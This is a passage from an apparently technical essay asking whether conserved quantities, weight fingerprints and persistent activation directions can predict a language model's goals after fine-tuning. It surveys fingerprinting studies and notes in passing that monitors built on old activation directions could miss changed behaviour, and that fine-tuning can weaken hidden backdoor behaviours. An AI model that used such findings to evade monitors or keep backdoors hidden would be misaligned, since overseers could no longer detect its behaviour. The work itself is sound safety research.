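A statistical association between imbalances and goals would not support the argument either. Suppose one developer's training recipe gave all its models large imbalances and a cautious manner. An observer could then guess a new model's manner from its imbalances, but fine-tuning could remove the caution and leave the imbalances unchanged.

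### Why the analogy with physics misleads

In physics, conserved quantities are informative because systems with different values usually behave differently. For example, a gas with high energy and angular momentum behaves differently from one with little of either. In a neural network, however, two weight settings on the same orbit have different imbalances but identical outputs. Sceptics conclude that conserved quantities are mostly coordinates along the flat directions, useful for calculations about training but of little interest to anyone studying a model's internals.

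One reply is that we should study the symmetries of a particular solution rather than those built into the architecture. While a ReLU neuron is dead, for example, gradient flow conserves each of its outgoing weights, but their values don't affect the function the network computes. The fact that the neuron is dead does matter, because it means the network computes that function with fewer parts. In this case, the conserved values add nothing to what we learn from knowing which symmetries the solution has.

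Another reply is based on a symmetry that exists before training. The distribution of standard random starting weights stays the same when any layer's activations are rotated. This symmetry belongs to the distribution over networks, and it simplifies calculations about wide networks. Drawing particular weights and training them on data breaks it. Partly trained networks might keep approximate symmetries of this kind, but that is still speculation and doesn't provide a quantity to measure in a given model.

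The best rejoinder is that Q affects later training, as the earlier fine-tuning examples showed, even though it carries no information about the present function. Zhao and colleagues also report in their survey that, in small two-layer networks, conserved quantities correlate strongly with how fast training converges and how sharp a minimum it reaches.

Anguita and colleagues come closest to predicting behaviour this way, using the relative scale of the two layers in their diagonal networks. An extreme example shows how much the relative scale can matter. Suppose two copies of a network start with an overall scale of 0.001 and learn f(x) = x₁ in pretraining. The developer then resets the output weights to 0.1, rebalances the positive and negative paths so that the output starts from zero, and fine-tunes each copy on a single example with input (1, 1) and desired output 1.

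| Relative scale at the start | Squared hidden weights after pretraining | Function after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 and 0.002 | 0.99·x₁ + 0.01·x₂ |
| −0.9999 | 0.0001 and 0.0000002 | 0.50·x₁ + 0.50·x₂ |

The first copy reuses the feature it learned in pretraining. In the second, the hidden weights are so small compared with the reset output weights that the network responds to both inputs in the same way. Given the input (0, 1), the copies now output 0.01 and 0.50. No test of the pretrained function could have revealed this difference in advance.

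This forecast does rely on a conserved quantity, the relative scale, but making it also requires knowing what pretraining taught the network, how the developer resets the weights and what the fine-tuning data are. Anguita and colleagues found that the starting scales also affect generalisation in transformers that learn modular arithmetic, where the exact theory does not apply.

No published study appears to have predicted a change in a language model's behaviour or goals from its conserved quantities. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could insert a mild invertible matrix and its inverse into each attention head of one copy of a model, check that both copies give the same outputs, fine-tune both on the same data, and compare their behaviour on inputs the data do not cover. Dominé and colleagues did this with linear networks, and Rosati and colleagues applied a drastic version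 to language models to make training fail. A mild version would show whether the imbalance matters at ordinary settings, and how its effect compares with that of changing the random seed.

### Invariant, conserved and persistent quantities

Some properties of a language model's weights survive fine-tuning well enough to identify the model, but they persist for a different reason than the conserved quantities in the argument.

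| | Along an orbit | During training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Stays the same | Usually changes | u·v |
| Conserved | Usually changes | Constant under gradient flow, whatever the data | u² − v² |
| Persistent | May change | Changes little if training is light | The direction of a language model's whole weight vector |

Weights can stay nearly the same through training without a conservation law, if the update is small compared with the weights. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with the base model its developer trained it from. In the median weight matrix, the difference was 9.4% of the size of the base weights. If such a change is perpendicular to the original weights, the cosine similarity between old and new weights (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 1/√(1 + 0.094²), or 0.996. A base model can therefore become an assistant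 while the direction of its weight vector barely changes.

### What weight fingerprints measure

Researchers use this persistence to identify which base model someone started from, for instance when they suspect a breach of licence. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) joined all the weights of LLaMA-7B into one vector and compared it with the vectors of other models. The cosine similarity was between 0.996 and 0.9998 for ten models made from LLaMA-7B by various kinds of further training, and at most 0.015 for four models of the same size trained independently from scratch.

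Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this comparison with a symmetry. Reordering neurons or inserting an invertible matrix between the query and key weights turns the weight vector a long way without affecting the outputs. Zeng and colleagues therefore built their fingerprint from invariants. If each row of X holds the embedding of one token, the three terms for a layer are

X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ, X·W_V·W_O·Xᵀ and X·W₁·W₂·Xᵀ,

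where W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward weights. Any matrix that a symmetry inserts cancels inside these products. For X they chose the 4,096 rarest tokens in a large body of text, because further training changes rare tokens least. That choice already concedes that training can move the fingerprint. On these terms, the descendants' similarity to LLaMA-7B ranged from 0.91 to 0.9995, and that of the unrelated models from 0.0003 to 0.032.

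Zeng and colleagues also argued that a model cannot lose this similarity and stay useful. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions while penalising its similarity to the original. At a cosine of 0.97, its average benchmark score had fallen from 62.5 to 40.3, and further reductions brought the score close to chance. But as they point out, symmetries can reduce the cosine much further without hurting performance. Low similarity is therefore harmless in itself, and the damage came from the way this training reduced it.

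Later tests show how the fingerprints weaken with further training. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with six descendants that had received very different amounts of it. Both of Zeng and colleagues' measures stayed above 0.99 for models trained on up to 1.8 billion more tokens. The table shows four of the six models, and its last two columns give fingerprints based on activity. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares which inputs produce similar activations in each model. *AttnDiff*'s own measure records how attention shifts when one word reverses a sentence's meaning, as in "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".

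| Further training | Weight direction | Invariant products | Activations | Attention shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 13 billion tokens | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| 700 billion tokens | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

After 700 billion tokens of training, the invariant products are still far more similar to the original model's than an unrelated model's are, but about half of the similarity is gone. A conserved quantity would not vary with the amount of training in this way.

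Ritch's own measure shows the same drift in finer detail. It is a distance between models that ignores the known symmetries, so it is zero for equivalent models, and it reaches about 1.571 (a right angle, in radians) for models with nothing in common. In Pythia-410M, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, the squared distance to the final model was almost exactly proportional to the sum of the learning rates for the remaining training steps (R² = 0.98). Ritch calls this a training clock. The distance is invariant under the symmetries by design, but it is far from conserved during training, since it changes with how much training has happened.

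Ritch also followed two Pythia runs that began from the same weights and trained on almost the same text. The distance between them was 0 at the start, 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 after 143,000. By this measure, almost nothing of the shared starting point was left. Other measures may be more sensitive. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that depends on the random seed used to set a model's starting weights. It still identified the right descendant after continued training on computer code, where earlier methods failed. A faint trace of the starting point is enough to recognise a descendant, so this result doesn't show that a large part of it survives.

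Ritch compared the weight distance with a behavioural distance based on models' responses to a fixed set of prompts. This comparison is the important one for the argument about goals. The table gives medians, and the rows for pruning, distillation and continued pretraining are each based on fewer than ten pairs.

| Pair of models | Weight distance | Behavioural distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.141 | 0.249 |
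| Base model and version with continued pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Model and version with narrower layers | 1.056 | 2.843 |
| Teacher and a student trained to imitate it | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Independent models, same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent models, different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Continued pretraining changed the weights almost beyond recognition but left behaviour fairly similar, while cutting layers down kept more of the weights and changed behaviour greatly. Independent models from one developer behave more alike than those from different developers, though their weights are equally unrelated. The behavioural measure is coarse and does not test goals, but weight distance still clearly tracks ancestry better than it tracks behaviour. Ritch leaves open how far fine-tuning can move a model before its safeguards stop working, which is the question that matters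 most for safety.

A fingerprint that stays constant when training changes a model's goals cannot reveal those goals. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) summarises each weight matrix by how its largest eigenvalues fall off. Reordering neurons or rescaling a whole matrix leaves this number unchanged, but inserting a general invertible matrix between queries and keys would change it. The signature is nearly identical for Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1, so it cannot indicate what behaviour the model acquired in post-training. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead derives its fingerprint from the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. This fingerprint can also reveal tampering with safety training, but only because it changes when the model's refusals change.

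### Whether internal directions survive post-training

A model's goals may correspond to persistent directions in its activations. Recent evidence is mixed and comes mostly from small models.

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-2-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The same classifier was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned descendants of that model, but little better than chance on unrelated models. Fine-tuning had evidently preserved some of the directions that separate truth from falsehood.

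*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a less stable case. It compares the direction that separates reasoning problems from factual recall questions in Qwen3-0.6B with the corresponding direction in a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on school maths. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, was only about 0.45. Yet in both versions, a classifier trained on that version's own activations separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The distinction was still present after training, but its direction had changed, so a monitor built on the old direction might have missed it.

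The experiment used just 400 examples, and a classifier that saw only the words of the questions separated the examples almost as well, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. The cosine also depends on coordinates, so a symmetry that rotates all of a transformer's internal vectors would lower it without changing the function. Gradient training is unlikely to produce a pure rotation of this kind, but a comparison that allowed for one would be more convincing.

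Comparing a model before and after training also requires knowing how much two runs of the same training differ. Chen, Le and colleagues measured this difference for Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026). They split the model's activations into features, recorded which features in an earlier layer were active together with which features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The table gives the distance between two such sets of links, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no link in common.

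| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

All three kinds of training left well over 90% of the links in place. The change from supervised fine-tuning was clearly larger than the difference between reruns. The change from DPO was borderline, and the change from light reinforcement learning was within that difference, even though the model had improved at its task. Chen and colleagues conclude only that they detected no change in this last case, not that none occurred. Their causal tests did not consistently support interpreting the moved links as a changed mechanism.

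A direction can survive intact and still lose its influence. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity without removing them. A persistent direction would then be a reason to worry that the old behaviour could return, but it would be poor evidence of how the model behaves now.

### Data and degeneracy as better predictors

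Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues instead argue that the training data shape a model's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the model generalises. In their account, instruction tuning, learning from human preferences and training on written principles all work by changing the data that the model effectively sees. But many solutions can fit the same data equally well while using different internal algorithms, so they behave differently on new inputs. They quote Watanabe's warning that inspecting the parameters of such models cannot establish whether learning has followed the designer's intention, because the parameters have no unique role.

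On this view, someone forecasting the effect of fine-tuning should consider which patterns the data contain and how degenerate each competing solution is, which the learning coefficient measures. There is evidence that patterns in the data determine the order of learning in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. Small language models learn pairs of adjacent words first, then longer sequences, then structures such as nested brackets. The imbalance can take any value for any function, so it does not distinguish among these patterns.

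The backdoor experiments described earlier also support the explanation based on data, because a few examples that directly tested a hidden behaviour could weaken it quickly. However, the choice of optimiser mattered too.

The proposal is unproven as a forecasting method. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present a research programme, and the theorem behind it does not cover gradient descent. They consider the objections that understanding internal structure may be unnecessary for alignment, or too hard. They reply that a shallow, empirical understanding is unlikely to be enough for a powerful and dangerous technology. This is a reason to attempt the work, but it is not evidence that the work will succeed.

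The two approaches are compatible in the cases that can be solved exactly. In the diagonal network above, the fine-tuning example requires the two coefficients to add to 1, and the relative scale affects only how the network divides that total. If the developer adds a second example, with input (0, 1) and desired output 0, both copies end at f(x) = x₁, and the relative scale affects only how quickly they reach it.
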